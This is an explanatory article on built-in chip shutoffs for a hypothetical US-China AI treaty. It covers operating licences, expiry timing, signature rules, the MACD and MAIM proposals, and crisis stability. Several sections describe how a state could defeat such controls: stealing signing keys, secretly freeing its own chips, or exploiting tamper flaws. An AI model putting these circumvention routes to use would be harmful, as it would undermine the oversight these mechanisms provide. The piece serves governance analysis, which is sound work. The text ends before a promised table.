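# Would Built-In Chip Shutoffs Make the Collapse of an AI Treaty Safer or More Dangerous?

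## What is a compute denial tripwire, and what does crisis stability mean?

A compute denial tripwire is a mechanism, installed in advance, that disables or slows a state's AI chips when an agreed condition occurs or a required approval stops arriving. Under some proposals for a treaty limiting advanced AI, rival states would fit these mechanisms to their own chips and give each other the means to trigger them. It is unclear whether this would make a treaty's collapse safer or more dangerous. No state has tried such an arrangement, so the evidence is indirect and comes from design papers, formal models, arms-control practice and Cold War history.

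Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed to cap the computing power either may use to train an AI model, and each can cut off the other's AI chips. After three quiet years, A's monitors report that a group of B's data centres is drawing a third more electricity than its declared work should need, and that several thousand chips there have stopped sending status updates.

B's engineers may be replacing faulty hardware, or a cooling system may have failed. But B may also have begun a breakout, meaning a rapid advance, secret or open, beyond the treaty's limits. A's leaders can ask B for an explanation, wait for better evidence, or stop B's chips tonight. B's leaders notice that A has started asking pointed questions, and they can stop A's chips too.

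A and B are now in treaty breakdown, the period in which a party violates the agreement, leaves it, or seems to its rival to be leaving. This can happen even if nobody has cheated. If the silent chips are in a repair shop, A has had a false alarm (a warning of a violation that has not happened), but its leaders don't know that yet. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, major powers that already distrust each other could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A's leaders could make the same mistake about several thousand silent chips, because a hardware fault, a break-in by a third party and the first hour of a breakout may all look alike from A's side of the border.

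### Why chips, and why a switch installed beforehand

Chips are the point of control because most other ingredients of AI are hard to contain. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and a researcher can memorize a better algorithm and take it elsewhere. The chips that supply the computing power ("compute") for large training runs are physical objects that an inspector can count. Few firms can make the most advanced ones, and a big cluster needs as much electricity as a town. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI itself, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A treaty that capped ability directly would therefore be hard to verify. Chips are easier to count, but their number is only a proxy for ability,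 and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve and the same ability takes fewer chips.

Export controls, the most familiar way for governments to interfere with each other's compute, apply to chips that the buyer does not have yet. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The US Commerce Department had tightened the rules further that week, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. None of this stops a chip already running in a data centre in China. A tripwire would stop it, but to be very useful, the tripwire would also have to cover the chips a state makes for itself. Bessent also said that Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China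 is trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". As China makes more of its own chips, a shutoff built only into American ones would cover less and less of its compute.

Sabotage can disable chips that are already running, but the saboteur has to find a way in without the victim's consent, can't be sure it will work, and may get to use it only once. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, took long secret preparation, and Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards. With a tripwire, both sides know beforehand that the mechanism exists and roughly what it would do. It can therefore work as a threat, but the target also knows exactly which part to remove.

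With an ordinary off switch, the company that runs a data centre can power it down, and its government can order it to. This helps against a misbehaving model, but it doesn't help A if B's government has decided to cheat. A tripwire gives part of the control to another country. One way to do this is to require an operating licence, a signed, expiring authorisation without which a chip stops or slows. In a stricter version, the rival state must keep sending short-lived licences, called continue messages here, or the chips stop. If each bloc can disable much of the other's AI compute, the two have a mutual veto.

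### Crisis stability, and two things people confuse with it

Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is the condition in which neither side in a crisis expects to gain by acting first. Leaders compare how they would fare if they moved now with how they would fare if they waited and the other side moved. If waiting looks at least as good to both sides, the crisis has a chance to cool. Stability depends on what leaders expect, so a state that wrongly believes it must hurry is as dangerous as one that is right.

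If A can switch off the chips that B would cheat with, B probably has nothing to gain by breaking the treaty in calm times, and deterrence holds. But the threat restrains B only while its leaders believe that complying will spare them. If they become convinced that A will cut them off anyway, whether because of a misread electricity bill or for some worse reason, their fear of losing the chips becomes a reason to act quickly. A stronger threat therefore doesn't always make everyone safer, because a shutoff that has deterred B for years can push it to act in a crisis.

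Nuclear planners faced this problem with missiles that carried several warheads each and sat in fixed silos. These missiles were a formidable deterrent, but they were a worry in a crisis because each one could destroy several enemy missiles if launched first and would be a valuable target if its owner waited.

Arms-race stability concerns whether an arrangement pushes states to keep building over the longer term. Under a compute treaty, they would build reserve compute, meaning chips that the shutoff can't disable. The three properties can conflict here. If A and B both hold some reserve compute, each has less to fear from a sudden cut-off, which should make a crisis more stable. But the reserves also make cheating more attractive, and each state will want a larger reserve than the other.

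People also confuse two kinds of acting first, pre-emption and prevention. Pre-emption is acting because you believe the other side is about to act. Prevention is acting because the rival is growing stronger, a clash seems likely eventually, and you would rather have it sooner. Suppose A stops B's chips tonight. This is pre-emption if A does it because it thinks B will stop A's chips by morning. It is prevention if A does it because B's laboratories seem set to overtake A's in two years, in which case B's intentions tonight hardly matter.

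Rendall and colleagues draw on the theory and history of war to describe both motives in AI races generally. The preventive motive comes from shifts in power. Writers since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the shifts that follow from it, as a cause of war, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could shift power very fast. The pre-emptive motive comes from worries about a first strike, which might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the worries are unjustified. Applied to a compute treaty, their argument suggests that the two motives could merge when the response window is short. This window is the time in which a state can still answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. If A has two years, it can leave B's progress to diplomats, but if it has only three weeks, worrying about B's growth is hardly different from worrying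 about B's next move.

### Schelling's burglar

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the classic account of how a crisis can escalate even when neither side wants a fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot before the burglar does. The burglar can work that out too, which gives him more reason to shoot first, and so on.

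Neither the householder nor the burglar wants a gunfight, but one can start even if neither is foolish. The spiral requires an advantage in shooting first. If the householder were behind bulletproof glass, most of the urgency would disappear. The householder could safely wait instead of guessing what the burglar will do, and a burglar who saw the glass would know that.

Suppose A's analysts think there is a one in ten chance that B is breaking out. If that were all, A's leaders would wait. But they know B has noticed their questions. B may now expect to lose its chips and may be preparing to respond, which gives A a stronger reason to act tonight, even though nobody has learned anything new about the electricity. B's leaders are reasoning the same way about A. It therefore matters whether a chip shutoff works like the guns or like the glass.

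If side A shuts off side B's AI chips, B still has the ordinary computers that issue licences for A's chips. B can then shut off A's chips by revoking those licences or by stopping the messages that keep the chips running. Shutting off the other side's chips first therefore doesn't disarm it as destroying its missiles would. If both mechanisms work and both sides know it, neither has much to gain by rushing.

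The trouble comes from what a state might do besides triggering the shutoff. It could secretly free its own chips from the shutoff, which is called circumvention here. If B did this and then cut off A's chips, B would have advanced AI and A would not. B could also use hacking or missiles to attack the sites from which A controls the shutoff, or hit A's data centres directly. All of these work better before A has acted than after.

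The mechanism may deter breakout, since a state has little reason to start a forbidden training run that its rival can halt. It would also give A a milder option than bombing a data centre. But it gives each state a reason to free its chips, or to strike, before the other can cut it off. Even a government that means to keep the treaty might want a way around the shutoff as insurance against its rival's bad faith or mistakes. If A discovers this workaround, it will have trouble telling it from preparations for a breakout.

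Secrecy makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues note that, because cyberattacks can be clandestine, one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, and two sides might go to war both believing their chances were good. A tripwire could create this situation if A is confident because it expects to switch off B's chips, while B is confident because its engineers have secretly disabled the switch.

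How frightening this is depends on how much a breakout would be worth, and some experts doubt it would be worth that much. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. If leaders on both sides believed these arguments, A could tolerate a few weeks of doubt about B's data centres. The doubters may well be right about the technology, but that would calm a crisis only if leaders in both capitals believed them at the time.

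### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed responding to a broken deal by destroying or disabling AI compute on both sides, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, deals with verifying the location of exported chips and would not let China shut off chips in the United States.

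Washington and Beijing do have talks on AI, but these are new and fairly limited. An earlier channel, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of administration in Washington. In Lima later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the two countries' September 2026 summit, counted this as their only concrete understanding on AI.

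Talks resumed on 20 September 2026, when Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), they did not discuss chip export controls. Those controls are the main dispute over the hardware that a tripwire would act on. Xi's state visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". The governments also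 agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A would want a working channel on the night of the odd electricity readings so it could ask B about them, though the channel would not let A check the answer. A week later, EconoTimes observed in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that public statements did not specify who would staff the US-China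 channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In an interview the next day, reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said the terms included that a human being should always be involved before any major military operation begins. It is unclear whether switching off a rival's data centres would count as such an operation. If it would, a tripwire that fired without a human decision would break the agreement.

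## How would the chips be disabled, and who would hold the keys?

In the main published designs, B's chips need continuing permission from A to run, and A disables them by withholding that permission rather than by sending a stop command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a stop command. Blocking the permission would not help B avoid a shutdown, because its chips would stop without it.

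This limits what A's leaders could do on the night of the odd electricity readings. They could stop signing new permissions immediately, but B's chips would keep running until their existing permissions expired, which could take hours or months depending on the design.

### How an operating licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version. The licence is a small file that contains a count of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), the identity of one chip, and a serial number. An authority signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the authority holds. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The authority can send the file by any route, even email, because altering it would invalidate the signature.

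When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine. If all three checks pass, the chip records the serial number so that nobody can use the same licence twice, adds the licence's allowance of cycles to a meter, and runs normally. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and searches for another licence, and it won't compute anything without one. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, that is about a week of continuous work.

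*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory as alternatives to metering clock cycles. The choice of meter affects what A knows in a crisis. If licences expire on a set date, A knows when B's chips will stop. If they expire after a set amount of work, B can make them last longer by running its chips less, so A knows how much more computing B can do but not when the chips will stop. For a treaty that caps computing power, it may be more useful to know how much computing B has left.

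An expired licence can also slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, enough for some ordinary services but not for a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues mention a similar existing commercial system, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences that unlock extra functions on chips they have bought.

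Because a single check would be a weak point, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits inside the chip, each doing a simple but essential job such as routing data. Each circuit generates a random number, the authority signs it, and the circuit works until the allowance granted by that signature runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

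In this design, a chip has no allowance when it powers on. Once A has stopped signing, any power failure at B's data centre disables the chips there immediately, because they restart with no allowance and can't get a new one. A one-minute grid fault could therefore shut down chips that would otherwise have run for days, and B's leaders might not believe the fault was accidental.

Petrie warns that the chips would stop for good if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, and recommends keeping backups in several places. So B would only harm itself by bombing the building where A keeps the keys to B's chips. B would gain far more by stealing the keys, since it could then sign its own licences.

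### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose each of B's chips has a licence of length L that is renewed only when it expires, and the expiry dates are spread evenly. When A stops signing, the time left on the licences ranges from minutes to almost the full term, with an average of L/2. After a time t, the share of chips still running is 1 − t/L, and the last chip stops at L.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give three months as an example of how long a version of a chip's built-in software might stay valid, and one month for early versions. If operating licences lasted as long, A's refusal would work as follows:

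| Licence length | Average time until a chip stops | Chips still running after a week | Last chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 45 days | 92% | After 90 days |
| One month | 15 days | 77% | After 30 days |
| One day | 12 hours | None | After 24 hours |

With three-month licences, B's chips would still do as much work after the refusal as the whole fleet normally does in 45 days. That might be enough to finish the training run that A was worried about. A three-month licence is therefore closer to a trade sanction than to a way of stopping B quickly in an emergency.

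L/2 is the average over all the days on which a crisis might begin. But if all the licences expire on the same date, B could start a planned breakout the day after a renewal and have the full 90 days before its chips stopped. Staggered expiry dates would prevent this, but A could then never stop all the chips at once.

L/2 is also too low if chips renew early, because they then hold more unused licence time when A stops signing. Petrie's 2025 design allows licences to last several days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, by satellite if necessary, or to carry the files in on a storage device. If a licence lasts three days and the chip renews it every day, the chip keeps running for two and a half days on average after A stops signing. If A issues licences in batches, L is the total time the batch covers.

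If each continue message were valid for an hour, withholding the next one would stop the chips in half an hour on average. But an hour-long network failure would stop them too, so a faster shutoff is also more likely to happen by accident.

### Other ways to stop a chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that supervises it. The supervisor's firmware, or built-in software, can expire. If the owner doesn't install a newly signed version every three months or so, the supervisor blocks the chip or restricts it to a few permitted uses. Because everyone receives the same update, a party that refuses to sign it stops its own chips too. With operating licences, which name individual chips, a party could instead cut off another's chips and keep its own running.

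A region lock stops a chip from working unless it can show that it is in an approved place. The chip contacts a "landmark" server at a known location, and the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes too long or never comes, the chip locks. The owner of the landmarks therefore has some power to disable chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the chips identify themselves, the owner could shut down a particular one by not answering it. Making the requests anonymous would prevent this, as would having chips accept landmarks run by several states. A tripwire, however, would make use of the owner's power to refuse.

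The enclosure can also contain microscopic fuses that blow if someone tries to open it, permanently ruining the chip. Petrie and colleagues deliberately keep this tamper response separate from everything else so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means A could not use it as a weapon.

Chips can also be stopped without built-in shutoffs. Anyone who controls a data centre's electricity can shut it down within seconds, or as soon as the backup supply runs out. A's inspectors might have access to the switches under an agreement, but otherwise A would need a cyberattack or a strike on the grid. A could also destroy the chips, either by having inspectors crush them under a treaty or by using missiles without one. That would set B back by however long it takes to make and install new chips. The AI Futures Project's MACD plan covers both destroying and disabling compute, but the difference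 matters a great deal if B turns out to be innocent, because destroyed chips have to be replaced.

| Method | Speed | Reversible? | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Half the licence length on average | Yes, with a new signature | A firmware version may suit some existing chips; secure hardware needs research |
| Expiring firmware | Up to the lifetime of the current version | Yes, with a signed update | The sealed supervisor needs research |
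| Region lock | At the next location check | Yes, once a check succeeds | Location checks are close; a secure lock needs research |
| Tamper-triggered fuses | At once, but only if someone tampers | No | Needs research |
| Cutting power | Seconds, or longer with backup power | Yes, though licensed chips may restart with no allowance | Available now, with access to the site or grid |
| Physical destruction | As fast as people or weapons can reach the site | No | Available now |

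Existing methods require A to act inside B's territory, by agreement or by force. Remote methods that B could recover from are mostly slower, and nobody has built them securely enough to resist a government.

### Who can shut down whom

A chip can hold several public keys and require more than one signature on a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe three possible rules for a group of governments: the licence needs signatures from all of them, from a majority, or from any one.

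With only two blocs, a chip's licence can require both signatures or just one. A majority rule would require both, since a majority of two is two. If both must sign, each bloc can stop the other's chips by refusing, which gives it something to bargain with. If one signature is enough, each bloc can sign its own licences and neither can stop the other's chips.

A third signatory, C, makes the majority rule different:

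| Rule | Who can stop B's chips? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | A alone or C alone | One state can hold the others to ransom |
| Two of the three must sign | A and C together | Two states can gang up on the third |
| Any one signature is enough | Nobody, as long as B signs for itself | The rule can't restrain a signatory |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the last rule to protect against abuse. Any major state could keep a chip running, so disabling one would require all of them to agree. This could work against a smuggler or a terrorist group that no government will vouch for, but it would be useless against a great power that had broken the treaty. Under the majority rule, A would have to persuade C before acting, which would delay A just as much if B really was cheating as if A had misread an electricity bill.

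States could also have different numbers of votes. If a decision needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone with n − k + 1 votes, so if it needs seven of ten, four votes are enough. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block a decision alone, because otherwise the other states could, for example, pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

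In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every approver must sign each firmware update, and each update expires after a limited time. This stops any one state from adding a rule that suits it without the others' consent. But it also gives each approver a veto over the next update, and if talks on that update fail, every chip locks when the current one expires. An approver could let the deadline approach and demand concessions for its signature. The veto would be harmless if the old rules stayed in force until everyone agreed to change them.

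Normally, an approver that carried out a threat to withhold its signature would hurt itself, since its own chips would stop along with everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly disabled the shutoff on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, wait for its rivals' chips to lock, and be the only state whose chips still worked. To its rivals, the refusal would look like a negotiating tactic.

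Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version when they can't all agree on a new one. If one signature is enough for an extension, no approver can block it to extract concessions, but a state might quietly keep some of its own chips on old rules after agreeing to stricter ones. If an extension needs a majority, two of three approvers can still make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage, perhaps to force fairer sharing of AI's benefits or higher safety standards. They also consider leaving every approver with a full veto, reasoning that the whole world has a stake in whether AI development goes ahead.

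This remedy would undermine a tripwire, because if B can extend its own permission, A's refusal has no effect. A could withhold the same signature to stop B from cheating or to extort a concession, so a rule that removes one power also removes the other. The best a treaty can do is make it harder for A to use the power alone, for example by requiring a second government to refuse as well.

Joint control also raises the question of what a chip should do when a signatory doesn't answer, which Ansari lists as an open problem. A might be refusing, or its signing centre might have lost power. If the chips stop, an accident in A disables B's chips. If they keep running, A can't stop them by staying silent, though the mechanism is supposed to let it do so.

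### Could anyone build it now?

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated both off switches inside chips and remote disabling as needing research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Politically, Ansari put remote disabling in the lowest category, because many states would refuse to depend on whoever held the switch. Joint control of training runs by several governments was rated speculative on technical grounds too. Checking two signatures is hardly more difficult than checking one, so much of the difficulty is in managing the keys, choosing the signatories and dealing with those that don't respond.

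The mechanisms a treaty most needs are therefore among the least mature. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take another four years to get them into enough chips. On those figures, a programme that began today would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, older chips without the mechanism would serve as reserve compute, even if nobody planned it.

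Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could write a firmware-only version in about six months and send it to chips already in use. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features. But this version would be vulnerable to people with physical access to the chips, and in a treaty breakdown those people work for the government that the tripwire is meant to restrain. Even the more secure 2025 design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. The case that matters for a treaty between great powers is a state openly unlocking its own chips, which Petrie treats as a more ambitious case to defend against.

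Ansari thinks the right standard is hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, since no hardware can be completely tamper-proof. That standard is sensible for verification but less reassuring for a tripwire, because A could learn from a broken seal that B may have freed its chips and still have no way to stop them.

### Finding a chip is not the same as stopping it

American politicians have argued about chip security for more than a year, and the measure closest to passing in Congress concerns where chips are, not whether they can be shut off. To check a chip's location, a landmark server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Ansari rates software for this as near-term. The check records roughly where the chip is, and the chip keeps running whatever the result.

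In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, adopted the tracking proposal. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and it would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them.

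The bill has since become looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including location signals and periodic on-site audits, and gives it a year after enactment to impose them. The stated aim is to detect whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

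The industry resisted even these tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The company's later conduct fits Foster's account. On 1 December IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neocloud" firms outside the United States, which rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of its chips. This makes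 tracking look feasible, but it is not evidence that Nvidia could build an off switch strong enough for a treaty.

The bill may soon become law as part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a set of chip measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, called this the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, and expected the defence bill's text within days. The best known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would for at least 18 months bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line.

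According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to pursue the other half of his plan in the new year with a stricter bill, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to a compute denial tripwire. But it would be an American law, and unless Washington shared the signing keys, it would let the United States stop chips in other countries without giving them similar power.

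In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking and claims that remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, when Congress moved to put the three bills into the defence bill, China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

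Under a treaty, China would have to accept openly the kind of shutoff power that its regulator accused Nvidia of hiding. It might agree if it had the same power over American chips, but each side would still have to trust that the hardware did only what the treaty described. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the designs and having experts from both blocs justify every choice, because subtle flaws are hard to find afterwards. They cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They also suggest examining a random sample of finished devices in great detail. If inspectors checked one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 had been doctored, and a more than 99% chance if 5,000 had been.

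If the blocs can't work together even on that, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two supervising processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. If a bloc used a hidden flaw in its own processor, the outputs would no longer match and the chip would lock. The arrangement for the enclosures could be simpler, with each bloc building those around the other's chips, since each wants a box that the other can't open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's licence-checking processors, because a deliberate flaw there might let A restrict B's chips in ways that B had never agreed to.

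## How is the threat supposed to hold a treaty together, and would it be carried out?

A shutoff restrains B only while B's leaders expect A to use it. Using it would hurt A too, because B could answer by stopping A's chips. The most detailed plan for such a treaty is designed to make this harm large, so that neither side uses the shutoff in an ordinary dispute. Critics reply that the harm might keep A from using the shutoff at all.

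### Mutually assured compute destruction

The plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public, and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. They also accept mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD. *AI 2040* recommends this path, which it calls "Plan A", but doesn't predict that governments will take it.

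Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the purpose of MACD in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. While the deal lasts, both countries keep building data centres, and the extra chips would make a later breakout much faster. If the deal failed, each country would therefore destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, leaving both with roughly the chips they had at the start. The deal could fail because one country openly begins a breakout or stops letting others see what its data centres are doing, or because of something unrelated, such as a war over Taiwan.

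Each country would have two ways to destroy the other's compute. One is to stop sending the continue message that the other's chips need to keep running. Kokotajlo grants that people may distrust this method, since someone might hack it or build in a way around it.

The other method is location. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could move in on the American data centres, and the staff would presumably wreck their own chips to keep them from China. The same would happen to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Nobody would have to fire missiles at northern Virginia, where many American data centres stand close to Washington. Kokotajlo recommends both methods. He hopes such destruction would be "an off-ramp from World War III", though he admits it could still lead to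 a world war.

Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host the data centres. Kokotajlo thinks that if they refused, other countries would volunteer in return for money and influence. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the hosts as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. The hosts' attitude would affect the threat, because a host government could destroy the data centres on its own initiative or resist foreign troops who came to destroy them.

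A third AI power would further complicate the siting of data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes a scenario in which Europe has caught up and placed some data centres within America's reach and the rest within China's. The United States would then have to rely on China to help stop a European breakout, and China and Europe could break out together.

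Kokotajlo expects most disputes to end well before anyone destroys compute. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on a method that lets AI systems keep learning on the job, and the method also breaks the techniques that keep those systems safe. Because the research is public, outsiders notice quickly. China's regulator may stop the work. If it doesn't, the United States can complain, impose tariffs or leave China out of the next Olympics. The United States would destroy China's compute only if the work frightened it more than losing its own compute did. Kokotajlo concludes that the more frightening a project is, the less likely it is to go ahead. He also wants governments to lose enough by deleting each other's compute that they don't do it over a failed trade deal.

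### Bargaining and sabotage

The mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe uses similar technology, but a government would use it to win concessions. Kokotajlo wants to rule out that kind of everyday pressure. Under MACD, only the fear of retaliation would stop A from withholding a continue message over a tariff.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the theory that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps by quietly corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. This threat requires no treaty or special chips. Supporters of the theory think it already describes relations between the AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

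With MACD, the doubt is about whether anyone would use the mechanism. A's leaders might find covert sabotage easier to go through with. If A secretly corrupts B's training run, A's own data centres keep working, at least until B finds out, and A's voters hear nothing about it. But A can't demonstrate the sabotage beforehand, because B would fix the weakness, so B might ignore a threat that A intended to carry out.

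| | MACD | Mutual veto | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in advance | Shutoffs in the chips; data centres within the rival's reach | Shutoffs in the chips | Nothing |
| What A does to B | Disables or destroys B's post-deal compute | Refuses a permission that B's chips need | Sabotages B's project by hacking or force |
| Intended use | Last resort against a breakout | Bargaining | Stopping a bid for dominance |
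| Likely cost to A | Its own post-deal compute | A matching refusal by B | Retaliation, possibly war |

### Whom does the fear of retaliation protect?

MACD takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The United States doesn't bomb Russia because Russia would bomb it back. Forethought applies the same logic to chips. The United States wouldn't destroy China's data centres because China would then destroy America's. Fear of retaliation prevents nuclear war, which both sides dread, but under MACD it protects data centres, including those of a country that is breaking the treaty.

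Suppose B has begun a breakout that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and A's data centres are running normally. If A shuts off B's chips, B will have a strong reason to shut off A's, because otherwise only A would have working AI. A can therefore be nearly certain that B will retaliate, but B can only guess whether A will act.

The United States faced a similar problem when it promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. A Soviet attack on Paris would have left New York standing, so the United States would still have had its own cities to lose by responding. De Gaulle doubted the promise enough to build a French nuclear force. The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, so we don't know whether the United States would have kept its promise.

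The loss would be certain and immediate for A, and it would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI. It would also extend beyond data centres. Forethought points out that B could soon replace its chips if it kept its chip factories, and could soon replace the factories if it kept its robots. The AI Futures Project's plan therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the rival can easily destroy. In Forethought's reading, carrying out the threat in full would mean destroying most of the physical economy by the 2030s. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips as a preview of the political pressure. Those controls cost one company some sales, and a government about to wreck most of its own economy would face far greater pressure.

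A might accept this loss and still not win the race. B could copy its new models and research to a safe place before its data centres shut down, and so be ahead when the race resumed. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because most of the remaining reserve compute would be American.

### How frightened would A have to be?

A does better by firing only if B's breakout is likely enough to end in disaster. Let p be the probability that it would, D the harm A would suffer if it did, and V the harm to A of losing its own compute. Firing removes only a fraction r of the danger, since B may have copied its models or may rebuild. The expected harm that firing prevents is therefore r × p × D, which is greater than V only if p is greater than V/(rD).

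These are the smallest probabilities of disaster that would justify firing when D is 100. The values are invented, but they illustrate how the threshold moves.

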